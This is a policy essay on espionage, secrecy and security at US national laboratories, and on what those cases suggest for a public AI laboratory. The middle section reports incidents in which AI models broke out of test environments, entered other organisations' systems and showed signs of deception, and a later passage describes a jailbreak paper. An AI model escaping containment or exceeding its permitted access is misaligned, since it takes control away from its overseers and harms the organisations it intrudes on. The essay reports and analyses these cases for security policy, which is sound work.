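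Cochran offered no evidence about espionage, and in 2021 the FBI arrested Jonathan Toebbe, a Naval Reactors engineer who had smuggled out restricted documents a few pages at a time and tried to sell them to a foreign country. Still, Naval Reactors suggests that a publicly owned laboratory can have a clear chain of command. DOE's confusion arose because Congress had merged dozens of agencies and programmes into one department in 1977, and a private conglomerate assembled that way could have had the same trouble.

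### Did the National Nuclear Security Administration fix it?

Congress chose the semi-autonomous agency. The NNSA opened on 1 March 2000 inside DOE, with its own administrator to run the weapons laboratories and plants. Clinton objected to the limits on the energy secretary's authority and told Richardson to perform the administrator's duties himself until the Senate confirmed someone.

The first embarrassment came within three months, when Los Alamos staff discovered that the emergency team's two hard drives were missing. The laboratory took more than three weeks to tell DOE.

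In July 2004 Los Alamos reported two more classified disks missing, and a few days later a laser injured a student's eye. The director, Peter Nanos, halted almost all work at the laboratory, and some of it did not restart until early 2005. Investigators then concluded that the disks had never existed. Someone had created bar codes for them in the inventory, but nobody had used the codes. This was a real security problem, because nobody could use an inventory that listed nonexistent disks to tell whether a real one was missing. But shutting down the laboratory was an expensive way to discover it, with official estimates of the cost ranging from about $120 million to $370 million.

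DOE had already announced in 2003 that it would open the Los Alamos contract to competition, and in June 2006 a company that included the engineering firm Bechtel took over from the University of California. That October, police investigating drugs in a Los Alamos trailer home found classified laboratory documents. A woman who had worked on the laboratory's archives had taken them home. She took most of them before the contractor changed, so the new operator was hardly to blame, but the case shows how long such a loss can go unnoticed. A few years later, under Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman, DOE's inspector general criticised an NNSA laboratory over laptops that foreign researchers had brought in. According to Lobsenz, counterintelligence staff there had worried that the visitors could get into the internal network and download data.

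The Rudman panel had thought guards and fences were the one strong area of security. On 28 July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, and reached the building that holds the country's main stock of highly enriched uranium. They spray-painted slogans on it before a guard arrived. Sensors had detected them, but false alarms were so common that guards did not react quickly, and some cameras had been broken for months. One contractor employed the guards and another maintained the cameras, so neither was in charge of the whole system. Sandia had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it had nine security offices.

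DOE's insider-threat programme, which began in 2014, had the same fault. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) found that more than eight years later DOE had not put seven required measures in place, despite nearly 50 findings and recommendations from outside reviewers. The senior official in charge worked in the security office, but the staff who analysed incidents belonged to the counterintelligence office, which reported separately to the energy secretary. The budget set aside no money for the contractor-run weapons sites to carry out their part of the programme. Fox News, citing the audit, reported about 250 insider incidents in 2017. Most were unintentional, but GAO classed 100 as serious, including cases where staff sent classified information over unclassified systems.

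DOE moved faster after that audit. In December 2024 it put the analysis centre under the senior official and replaced the four vague duties of each site's working group with 14 specific ones. By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations. The two that remain open concern tracking reviewers' findings and working out how much money and staff the programme needs. Cybersecurity is less settled. The inspector general warned in December 2025 that DOE had no department-wide framework to govern AI and cybersecurity, MeriTalk reported. The following spring, an audit by the accounting firm KPMG identified eight areas for improvement in DOE's cybersecurity governance, according to *Audit Identifies 8 Improvement Areas in DOE Cybersecurity & IT Governance Program* (Edwards, 2026).

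No one has publicly shown that a foreign government obtained a US warhead design from the laboratories after 2000. That is mildly encouraging, but the United States learned of the W-88 loss only because a Chinese national brought in a document about it, so a later theft could easily still be unknown. The NNSA mostly failed to fix scattered responsibility. Congress created it within DOE without removing the overlap between the two, and DOE took another 24 years to put insider threats under one official. The progress since 2023 came when an outside auditor published specific faults and kept checking whether DOE had corrected them. A new public AI laboratory could start with one person in charge of security and outsiders who have the access and patience to keep checking that faults are corrected.

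### What would an AI laboratory have to guard?

The obvious target is the model weights. RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work because they embody the developer's whole investment in data, computing and research. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. But a large model's weights usually take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and the developer can keep them on a few central servers and limit how fast data can leave. Wen Ho Lee needed nearly 40 hours to move 800 megabytes in the 1990s. Networks are far faster now, but someone copying a frontier model still has to move a lot of data past any monitors the developer has installed.

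Training methods are harder to contain than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that some of the most valuable are short enough to leak in a phone call. The paper also notes that stolen weights work immediately, with no further research, while a thief needs computers, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method but can then improve every model they train with it. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a rival who obtained a year's worth of them could make up for a serious shortage of chips.

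Fuchs stole knowledge of how to build a bomb, which is comparable to the methods for building an AI model. Stolen weights would be more like a finished bomb that the thief could copy freely, although the thief would also need a lot of hardware to run a large model for many users.

AI secrets also go out of date sooner. Mascheroni's knowledge of nuclear weapons was still sensitive 20 years after he left Los Alamos, while a leading AI model usually has better successors within a year or two. An AI laboratory would have to catch thieves quickly, though it would not have to keep most of its secrets for decades. Investigators identified Fuchs five years after he arrived at Los Alamos, and in that time any good or harm from a stolen AI model would already have happened.

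RAND published a scale for this problem in 2024, in a report on securing model weights. A summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author (Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*), says that the report identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each. It then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

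| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who are not concentrating on this target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adds a parallel scale for training methods and lists 44 ways to steal them. The 20 experts they consulted rated human spying and staff carelessness as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including the weakest. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which becomes stricter at each security level. At the top two levels, a developer would need isolated and shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Los Alamos had most of these restrictions during the war,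 but they did not stop Fuchs from spying. Strict compartments would probably protect a training method from junior staff and outsiders, but would be less effective against the few dozen people who design the whole system.

### How secure are the companies?

The companies do not publish their security levels. In the talk *Security*, a speaker at an event held by the research organisation FAR.AI estimated that most frontier laboratories were between finishing SL2 and reaching a solid SL3, and that the most advanced perhaps had some SL4 measures. If so, a determined foreign intelligence service could probably steal the laboratories' model weights.

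Insider theft has already happened at a private AI developer. Starting in May 2022, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software to a personal account while making plans with Chinese technology companies. Despite its computing expertise, Google took more than a year to notice, discovering the copying around the end of 2023. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Like Lee, Ding had legitimate access and moved files out of a protected system over many months. But Google had evidence of who had copied what and where it went, and the courts could hear that evidence without exposing a nuclear secret.

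Outside suppliers are another weak point. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had reached its restricted Claude Mythos model through a supplier's systems. The group apparently got to use the model, which is much less serious than having a copy of its weights, because the company can cut off a user.

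In July 2026 the companies disclosed a different kind of failure, in which AI models were the intruders. OpenAI (2026) reported that several of its models broke out of an isolated test of their hacking skills, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. OpenAI's security team noticed the activity, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems.

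Anthropic then reviewed records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered other organisations' real systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic and an outside testing partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up, so the models had internet access even though they had been told they did not. The earliest incident was in April. Rep. Casar's office objected in a letter that it had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would have found it without OpenAI's disclosure.

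None of these incidents involved stolen weights, and Anthropic said the test systems had no access to its sensitive internal systems. But a developer that cannot reliably keep its own model inside a test environment may also have trouble keeping a skilled attacker out of one. Anthropic already had the records that would have revealed the problem, but nobody looked at the right ones in time. The same thing had happened at Los Alamos, where the monitoring system flagged Lee's transfers in 1993.

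The companies did react quickly. By the end of August Anthropic was moving 150 product engineers to security work, ITPro reported, and had announced new rules for outside testers. DOE, by contrast, took 19 months to revise its insider-threat order after GAO's audit. A company can reassign staff in weeks because its managers control them directly, but it can move them back just as easily when a product is late.

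Anthropic has both postponed and pursued stricter security, according to its public list of safety goals. In May 2026 the company postponed experiments with very secure research environments to work on more ordinary improvements, and it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security to measure how much the security measures slowed down work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had given physical security less attention, "in favor of other work", and said it could not guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers.

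### What would a public laboratory add?

A weapons laboratory already has much of what the top security levels require. Its staff hold clearances, armed guards protect the site, counterintelligence officers work with the FBI, and its classified networks have no connection to the internet. An AI company would need years to build all this, so the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements written with AI companies and government partners, begins with construction, hardware purchases and organisational training.

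*AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes further and argues that private firms cannot reach SL5 alone. It says that only government can supply the secure sites and counterintelligence, and that a company has too little reason to pay for them because each extra layer of security costs more while most of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. The economic point is sound. A company would suffer if a rival stole its best model, but it would not bear all the harm if a hostile state used that model for weapons research.

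The laboratories' record weakens the case that a public laboratory would guard AI models better. In the 1990s DOE had every legal power that a top-level AI site would need, yet it let counterintelligence money go unspent. Government agencies, like companies, weigh security against other goals, and scientists and members of Congress reward them for results rather than for preventing thefts. The protections such a site would need also don't require public ownership. Private defence companies build secret aircraft and satellites with cleared staff in guarded buildings, under government rules. A private AI company could do the same if the government offered the clearances and threat intelligence and someone paid for the buildings.

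Guards and clearances do little to stop a model from misbehaving during a test, and public bodies have had this problem too. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its evaluation also found unauthorised actions by agents using OpenAI's models, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. A classified network with no connection to the internet would have prevented the actions there, and it would be a sensible place for the riskiest tests.

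But a closed network is inconvenient for research that depends on outside software, and staff under pressure will want exceptions. AI agents on the network would also be a new kind of insider, with wide access and no background to investigate. Anthropic aims by January 2027 to have central records of all its critical development work, which AI will search for suspicious behaviour by people and models. DOE's programme was designed for people, and according to its inspector general, the department has not yet decided who governs AI.

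A public laboratory would probably protect model weights from outside hackers better than today's companies do, if it kept them on a classified network and made one official responsible for them. It would have only a modest advantage against a trusted researcher who leaks secrets from memory, which would come from vetting and the threat of prosecution under secrecy laws. It would lose its advantage against hackers if it had to share its models widely, as a laboratory serving universities or civilian agencies would.

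### Do partnerships with companies widen the exposure?

The laboratories are already sharing models with companies. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, and in 2025 Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million to work with industry to build AI models for science. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that these partnerships make both sides more attractive targets and give attackers more ways in.

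The administration plans an American Science Cloud that would let government, universities and companies use the same scientific data. Wentz's first concern is that, as the laboratories harden their own systems, attackers have more reason to steal the data from a partner with poor security. Chinese state-linked hackers have already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts in this way. The classified weapons networks would stay separate, but AI training and data preparation often happen on less restricted systems, where an intruder looking for commercial secrets might also learn something about nuclear work.

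He also sees a danger of escalation. US officials who found a foreign hacker in such a system might mistake an attempt to steal a company's model for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal, and respond more forcefully than they would to ordinary industrial espionage. CSIS suggests that the risk of a harsher response could deter some attackers. It would deter only those who knew what they were breaking into, and the uncertainty that makes them cautious could also lead the United States to misjudge them. There is no public case so far of either such deterrence or such a misjudgment.

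The partnerships also have security benefits. A company can test its models on computers built for secret work, and the laboratories can use AI to detect intruders. Wentz wants strict identity checks for members of the Science Cloud, with the most sensitive data available only at the laboratories. He also wants the government to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure so that they receive more threat intelligence. These measures would protect the data more than the models, because a company that installs its weights at a laboratory creates another copy and depends on the laboratory's staff to guard it.

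## What did secrecy do to the science?

Since 1943, laboratory staff have worked under the restrictions that a top-security AI site would need. These restrictions kept bomb designs from most people who had no need to see them. They also slowed the correction of mistakes, cut scientists off from outside critics and helped officials hide experiments on hospital patients. DOE runs both open science and secret weapons work, so its history gives some idea of when secrecy does more good than harm.

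### How Restricted Data works

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was the first US statute to set up a programme to restrict the spread of information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. It continued the Manhattan Project's controls under the new civilian commission and named the protected information Restricted Data. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the current definition, which dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. That definition covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy.

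Most other US information becomes secret only when an official decides that releasing it would harm national security. Nuclear information is secret by default until an official removes it from the category called Restricted Data. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose book on the subject Physics World reviewed, points out that the law could make weapons information "born secret" no matter who thought of it. On that reading, a student with no clearance and no government money could create Restricted Data.

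The 1954 act opened nuclear power to private companies, so the AEC had to let some of them see these secrets under permit. The act also created a second category, which mostly concerns the military use of weapons, such as where they are stored. This category is now called Formerly Restricted Data, although the information in it is still secret.

Congress wrote the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* partly to let information circulate and so encourage scientific progress. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, officials must also keep reviewing Restricted Data and declassify whatever they can publish "without undue risk". But officials have reason to be cautious, because releasing something dangerous may end their careers, while nobody can identify the discoveries that secrecy prevented.

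In 1979, the journalist Howard Morland wrote a magazine article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* recounts that he had no clearance or access to Restricted Data, but his drawings were accurate enough that the government went to court to stop publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so the courts never settled whether it can forbid people to publish a nuclear secret they have worked out themselves.

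### Compartmentalisation at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, favoured strict compartmentalisation. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, thought scientists would solve the problem faster if they understood all of it. He held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff heard about progress and difficulties across the laboratory. Groves considered the colloquium a security risk and accepted it reluctantly.

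Groves was right about the risk, since Fuchs was one of the scientists with this broad access. But in the summer of 1944 Los Alamos had to give up its plutonium gun and reorganise around implosion within weeks. That would probably have been harder if staff had known only their own part of the work.

In a 1975 lecture about his time at Los Alamos, the physicist Richard Feynman described how stricter separation had slowed the work. The Army had sent young technicians to run calculations on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers were for. In nine months they finished three problems. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project, and the group then finished nine problems in three months, partly because its members began inventing better methods.

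Feynman's other story is about safety at Oak Ridge, where the people who handled enriched uranium did not know enough about the bomb to see the danger in storing too much of it together. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction in water, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to cause fission. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed workers moving uranium solution in large containers. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to explain the physics, and the engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

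Feynman told these stories thirty years later and enjoyed a good anecdote, so his figures may be rough. Still, it makes sense that people who know what their work is for are more likely to notice when something is wrong with it.

Compartmentalisation had benefits. Most of the tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge worked without knowing that they were helping to make a bomb, and a machine operator didn't need to know that to read a dial correctly. But the same rule did harm when it applied to people whose jobs required judgement. In AI research, a data centre technician can work without knowing the details of a training method, but a safety researcher trying to explain why a model lied in a test may need the training data, the scoring rules and the results of several other teams.

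Private companies face the same choice about secrecy. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had restricted who knew about its o1 model during development, and that team members had to check whether colleagues were on the project before discussing it in shared office space.

### Fusion research before and after 1958

Fusion shows the effects of secrecy on science better than most fields do, because the government declassified one branch decades before the other. In the early 1950s the AEC began a secret programme, Project Sherwood, to generate power by fusing hydrogen nuclei. Teams at Princeton, Los Alamos, Livermore and elsewhere tried to confine very hot gas, or plasma, with magnetic fields. The work was secret partly because a working fusion reactor would emit neutrons, which a government could use to make plutonium.

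Britain and the Soviet Union had secret fusion programmes too. In April 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov surprised British scientists by describing his country's experiments in a lecture at Harwell, Britain's main nuclear laboratory, which made secrecy harder to defend. The United States and Britain declassified nearly all their magnetic fusion research in time for a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958. There, scientists from the three countries discovered that they had duplicated much of each other's work, building similar machines and running into the same plasma instabilities.

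Openness did not prevent mistakes. In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably produced fusion reactions from heat, although Kurchatov had warned two years earlier that neutrons from such machines could have another cause. Lyman Spitzer, who led the Princeton work, published his doubts. Measurements by another group at Harwell then showed that the neutrons came from instabilities, and the British withdrew the claim in May, only four months after announcing it.

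The best evidence for openness came ten years later. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported that a machine called a tokamak had reached much higher temperatures than its rivals, and many Western physicists did not believe them. In 1969 a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the plasma and confirmed the result. Princeton soon converted its largest machine into a tokamak, and laboratories around the world did the same. Under the old secrecy rules, American scientists would probably have spent longer on a worse design.

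There are still no fusion power stations because plasma was much harder to control than anyone had expected, not because of secrecy. Progress was slow through most of the 1960s even with open publication. As far as is publicly known, no country has built a weapon using what it learned from magnetic fusion, so the 1958 decision to declassify the research appears to have done the United States little harm.

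Laser fusion stayed secret for much longer. It uses lasers to squeeze a small pellet of fuel, and some of the physics resembles that of a hydrogen bomb. The physicist Keith Brueckner pioneered one version in the 1960s, according to Scienceline. He worked with KMS Industries, a private company in Ann Arbor, Michigan. *born secret heavy burden of bomb* (2021), a review of Wellerstein's book, describes the trouble that Restricted Data caused for researchers like him, who regarded their ideas as their own. The AEC eventually let KMS continue at its own expense, under secrecy rules. In 1974 the company produced fusion reactions in a laser-compressed pellet before the government's laboratories did.

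DOE finally declassified most laser fusion research under Hazel O'Leary, who was energy secretary from 1993 to 1997. She also released a complete list of US nuclear tests and the size of the country's stocks of bomb material. Secrecy News (2021), a newsletter on government secrecy, describes this as the sharpest break in nuclear secrecy since 1945. It is hard to say whether the delay was justified. The research may have been dangerous to release in 1970 and harmless by 1993, after other countries had caught up, or officials may have overestimated the danger all along.

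### The 1947 memorandum

In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood told an AEC official at Oak Ridge to release no document about medical experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to mark papers on such work secret. Between April 1945 and July 1947 doctors connected with the bomb project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, almost none of whom knew what they were receiving. The doctors wanted to learn how the body gets rid of plutonium so that they could set safe limits for workers.

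Haywood gave no military reason for secrecy in the memorandum. Details of the experiments would have told an enemy little about making a bomb, but a lawyer or a newspaper could have used them. The patients' names became public only in 1993, through the work of the journalist Eileen Welsome. A committee appointed by President Clinton concluded in 1995 that the AEC had kept information about human experiments secret because it feared embarrassment and lawsuits. In the years after the memorandum, the AEC also held back unwelcome findings on reactor safety.

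Federal rules now forbid officials from classifying information to hide a crime or prevent embarrassment. But outsiders can't see the classified documents, so they can't check whether officials follow these rules.

Private organisations hide damaging information too. American tobacco companies concealed their own research on smoking for decades. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The government had more power to enforce secrecy, because it can prosecute people who reveal classified information. But it also kept records that a later energy secretary was able to open, while companies have no similar duty to preserve damaging files for historians.

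### Open work beside closed work

Most of the science laboratories' work was unclassified, even during the Cold War. Outside scientists can compete for time on the laboratories' shared machines, such as X-ray sources and particle accelerators, by submitting research proposals. DOE rewards openness but doesn't require it. Users who intend to publish generally pay nothing, while a company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost.

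A 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, protects unclassified research more widely. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities, and some officials wanted to control unclassified papers. The directive rejected this. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and it leaves such research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work. The directive was meant to make officials either classify research or leave it open, so that researchers would know whether their work was restricted.

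The closed laboratories need the open ones. Although angry about security, the Rudman panel wanted weapons scientists to stay in unclassified contact with other scientists, and it thought some foreign researchers' contributions were almost irreplaceable. Panel member Sidney Drell, a physicist, told the Senate that openness and protection were in tension but could be balanced, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999). The council of the American Physical Society warned that indiscriminate limits on the exchange of ideas would eventually damage national security too, because security depends on good science.

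### The Hamre commission

Security rules tightened after the Wen Ho Lee case and the loss of the Los Alamos hard drives. In October 2000 Energy Secretary Richardson set up a commission of 19 people from science, defence, intelligence and the police to examine the effects. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense who led the Center for Strategic and International Studies, chaired it. *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security*, by the commission's director, Witkowsky, describes its work. The commission looked at all the Department of Energy's laboratories because many of the new rules had affected unclassified work at places with few secrets.

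The Commission on Science and Security reported in 2002 that DOE's practices risked undermining both its security and its science. Scientists and security officers disagreed deeply about what needed protecting and how much, although the commission found no scientist who thought secrets unimportant and no security officer who wanted to isolate the laboratories. DOE had no system for comparing risks across its sites, so it could not explain why it spent security money where it did, and it ignored the research lost because of its security rules. Security funding had risen sharply, yet hardly any of it went towards replacing a slow, paper-based system.

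The commission wanted DOE to concentrate protection on the most sensitive work and relax it elsewhere. It recommended:

- using lie detectors mainly in investigations, and only sparingly to screen staff;
- abolishing vague labels for "sensitive unclassified" information, so that staff either classified a document or applied a control with a clear legal basis;
- letting laboratory directors use judgement about screening foreign visitors who came for unclassified work;
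- asking the president to reissue NSDD-189.

It also wanted each laboratory director to be both chief scientist and chief security officer, and it opposed a separate security budget under someone else's control. A director responsible for both can see how much a security rule hinders the research. But the Rudman panel had found that security money was being spent on other things, and a director judged mainly on discoveries will be tempted to divert it again. The arrangement would need an outside body that checks security and has some power over the director's job.

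Witkowsky writes that well-meant but badly designed rules were damaging creativity at the laboratories. This is plausible but hard to measure, because even if someone counted the hours wasted on unnecessary forms, the accounts would not include good physicists who decided never to apply.

### The dispute over foreign researchers

The debate over openness is now mostly about who may enter the laboratories, and China is the main concern. In 2018 DOE drew up a "risk matrix" to decide which unclassified technologies, including some AI, needed limits on foreign involvement. In 2019 it announced a ban on laboratory staff joining recruitment programmes run by certain foreign governments. Because the rule covered contractors, it affected about 100,000 people, according to Physics World's *US scientific societies warn security policies pose a danger to science*.

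Congress then further restricted access to the weapons laboratories. The defence law for fiscal 2025 barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of NNSA sites without a waiver. The Senate Intelligence Committee had voted 17–0 for a measure that would have imposed a similar ban at all 17 laboratories, but Congress left it out of the final law.

*Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025) records a hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on 20 February 2025. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the science laboratories in the first Trump administration, said that when he arrived, DOE allowed its researchers to work for China at the same time. He wanted to reverse the default and exclude citizens of hostile countries unless a senior official granted a waiver. He thought DOE had let individual laboratories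 make too many of these decisions. Senator Tom Cotton said that a visitor rejected by one laboratory could try another, and that China gave American scientists nothing comparable in return.

Geraldine Richmond, who held a similar post under President Biden, accepted that the threat was real and growing. But she defended research that scientists intend to publish anyway, and warned that about 60 per cent of doctoral-level computer scientists and mathematicians working in the United States were born abroad. Senator Martin Heinrich noted that immigrants won 36 per cent of Americans' Nobel Prizes in chemistry, medicine and physics between 1901 and 2023. Two of the Manhattan Project's leading physicists, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, came from Italy and Germany, which were wartime enemies. Cotton replied that he had no objection to immigrants who had become citizens or permanent residents. That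 only partly answers the point, because many of them first came as foreign students or visiting researchers.

Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer, argued for caution even in open laboratories. Visitors there can learn much that published papers leave out, such as raw data, practical know-how and failed experiments, without seeing any secret documents. She still opposed shutting out foreign researchers completely because she thought this would help China by depriving the United States of their talent.

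*Containment Breach* (2025), a December report by the House Select Committee on China, counted about 4,350 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that combined DOE funding or support with Chinese research ties. Roughly 2,200 involved China's defence research and industrial base. In one example, researchers at Oak Ridge and the University of Tennessee wrote a paper on electronic conductivity with a Chinese state-owned defence company. The Washington Times (2025) reported that DOE officials had told investigators they wanted Chinese scientists to see how advanced the laboratories were.

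The number of papers doesn't measure how much was stolen, because anyone in China could read them whether or not a Chinese scientist had helped write them. But Puglisi's point applies here too, because co-authors may share much more with each other than they publish. It is also hard to see why an American public laboratory should help a weapons company in a rival country at all, even with a harmless paper.

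DOE's intelligence chief, Jay Tilden, gave Congress the department's view the day after the report came out. In *Testimony of Jay Tilden* (2025), he said that China actively exploited American science, but he favoured controls tailored to the risk over blanket bans. He called attracting the world's best scientists "crucial to win the race on AI".

Eleven Republican senators disagreed the next month. In a January 2026 letter, published by Senator Tom Cotton's office's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), they asked for a ban on Chinese citizens at all the laboratories in order to protect the Genesis Mission. They argued that DOE had too few officers to vet everyone, that China hid its researchers' ties to the state, and that it could force even honest scientists to report what they had learned. Cotton and Senator Mike Lee wrote again in June with newer figures, which Senator Mike Lee's office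 (2026) released. The two letters give these approximate numbers:

| Fiscal year | What DOE counted | Chinese citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People approved for access, excluding permanent residents | 3,200 |
| 2025 | Short visits | 1,900 |
| 2025 | Long-term research assignments | 1,300 |
| 2025 | Employees | 2,100 |
| 2025 | Uses of shared facilities, in person or remote | more than 5,000 |

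Adding the rows for 2025 would not give a count of people, because the last row counts uses and someone may appear in more than one row. The June letter describes these researchers as "infiltrating" the laboratories, but it gives no example of a theft. It also does not divide the numbers by laboratory or subject, so someone analysing neutrino data at Fermilab would count the same as someone working on advanced chips.

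Some evidence suggests that skills do move to China. MeriTalk noted that a private intelligence report found that 162 Chinese researchers returned to Chinese universities and institutes between 1987 and 2021 after working at Los Alamos. At the 2025 hearing, Lee said that former DOE researchers were helping China build hypersonic missiles and submarines. A ban would have stopped these people from learning at American laboratories, but it would also have kept out those who came and stayed.

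The American Physical Society, which publishes some of the main physics journals, wrote that US physicists have benefited from large Chinese investments such as the Daya Bay neutrino experiment. It also criticised Chinese institutes for recruiting scientists under secret contracts. Its surveys in 2019 and 2020 showed falling applications and enrolment from international students, according to the American Institute of Physics.

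People stay away partly because they fear discrimination. The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) reported that more than 750 academics signed a letter opposing a bill to restrict research funding over foreign ties. The forum says that the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that ended in 2022, led to hundreds of US scientists of Chinese descent being targeted.

GAO's *Research Security* (2026) found that none of the five agencies it examined, including DOE, had checked whether their security reviews of research grants were fair. DOE disagreed with the recommendation to check because it had already designed its process to prevent discrimination, but that does little to show that the design works.

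Only the National Institutes of Health had data that GAO could analyse. Of the institutes' 657 allegations of improper foreign influence, 570 involved China, and most of the researchers under review identified as Asian. But cases against Asian researchers were about as likely as others to end in a finding of serious violations, which suggests that officials were not opening weaker cases against them. This result is not evidence about DOE, whose grant reviews GAO could not test in this way, or about access to the laboratories, which the audit did not cover.

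In August 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version of the proposed ban, the GATE Act, which adds Cuba to the list of countries. The bill would end access that visitors already have and require DOE to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). Senators Lee and Cotton had complained in June that Democrats were blocking the Senate bill in committee.

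Each side has a good argument, but about a different kind of work. Visitors can pick up valuable know-how in batteries, chips or AI, and DOE already has a risk matrix for limiting access to these subjects. DOE has much less reason to exclude a Chinese astrophysicist whose whole project will be public. If laboratories apply the matrix inconsistently, as Dabbar suspects, DOE could send the difficult cases to headquarters without banning everyone else.

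If a ban covered only the national laboratories, a Chinese citizen turned away from a public AI laboratory could still apply to a private company with more capable models. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that AI companies can keep recruiting abroad if they vet staff according to risk. A public laboratory that could not do the same would lose researchers to the companies without keeping many secrets from China.

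### What could an AI laboratory publish?

Publication is easiest to justify for accidents. Anthropic searched its test records for escapes only after OpenAI had disclosed one, and might not have looked if OpenAI had kept it secret. The same reasoning applies when a monitoring method fails or a training method teaches models to deceive, because other developers probably use similar methods. Publication also lets outside researchers repeat the experiment to check the result.

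A laboratory has better reasons to withhold model weights, working tools for breaking into computers, and detailed help with biological weapons. It might also withhold a training method that would let a careless developer catch up quickly.

Many findings belong in both groups. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. They were trying to make AI do what people want, and five years later the technique helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, a very successful product. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed that odd strings of characters could make several companies' chatbots ignore their safety training. Their paper alerted developers to the weakness but also showed other readers how to exploit it. A safety test can also lose its value once published, because its text may end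 up in the training data of the next model, which could then recognise the test.

Magnetic fusion was relatively easy to declassify because a tokamak is nothing like a bomb. AI safety research is more like laser fusion, because researchers study dangerous behaviour in the same models that developers are making more capable, and use many of the same methods. Officials took decades to decide which parts of laser fusion were safe to release. If an AI laboratory took even two years, the models its advice covered would be obsolete by the time it was published.

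Researchers can often publish a finding without the details needed to reproduce it. Those who discover a software flaw commonly tell the manufacturer first and the public after it is repaired, and AI laboratories could do the same with many attacks on models. For nuclear weapons, the NNSA has already tried a different approach with Anthropic. It gave the company a list of warning signs that did not reveal weapons secrets, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter for dangerous conversations. Anthropic announced in 2025 that the filter had been right about 96 per cent of the time in early tests. A House bill from July 2026 would set up a permanent programme at DOE and the NNSA to evaluate AI's nuclear risks, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

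Extending something like Restricted Data to AI in general would be a mistake. AI methods come from companies, universities and hobbyists in many countries, so American researchers would often break the law by discovering what foreigners were free to publish. NSDD-189 is a better model for a public AI laboratory. Staff would publish by default, and managers would have to identify each secret and justify keeping it. Each secret should expire after about a year unless someone renews it, because the existing duty to keep reviewing Restricted Data has no deadline.

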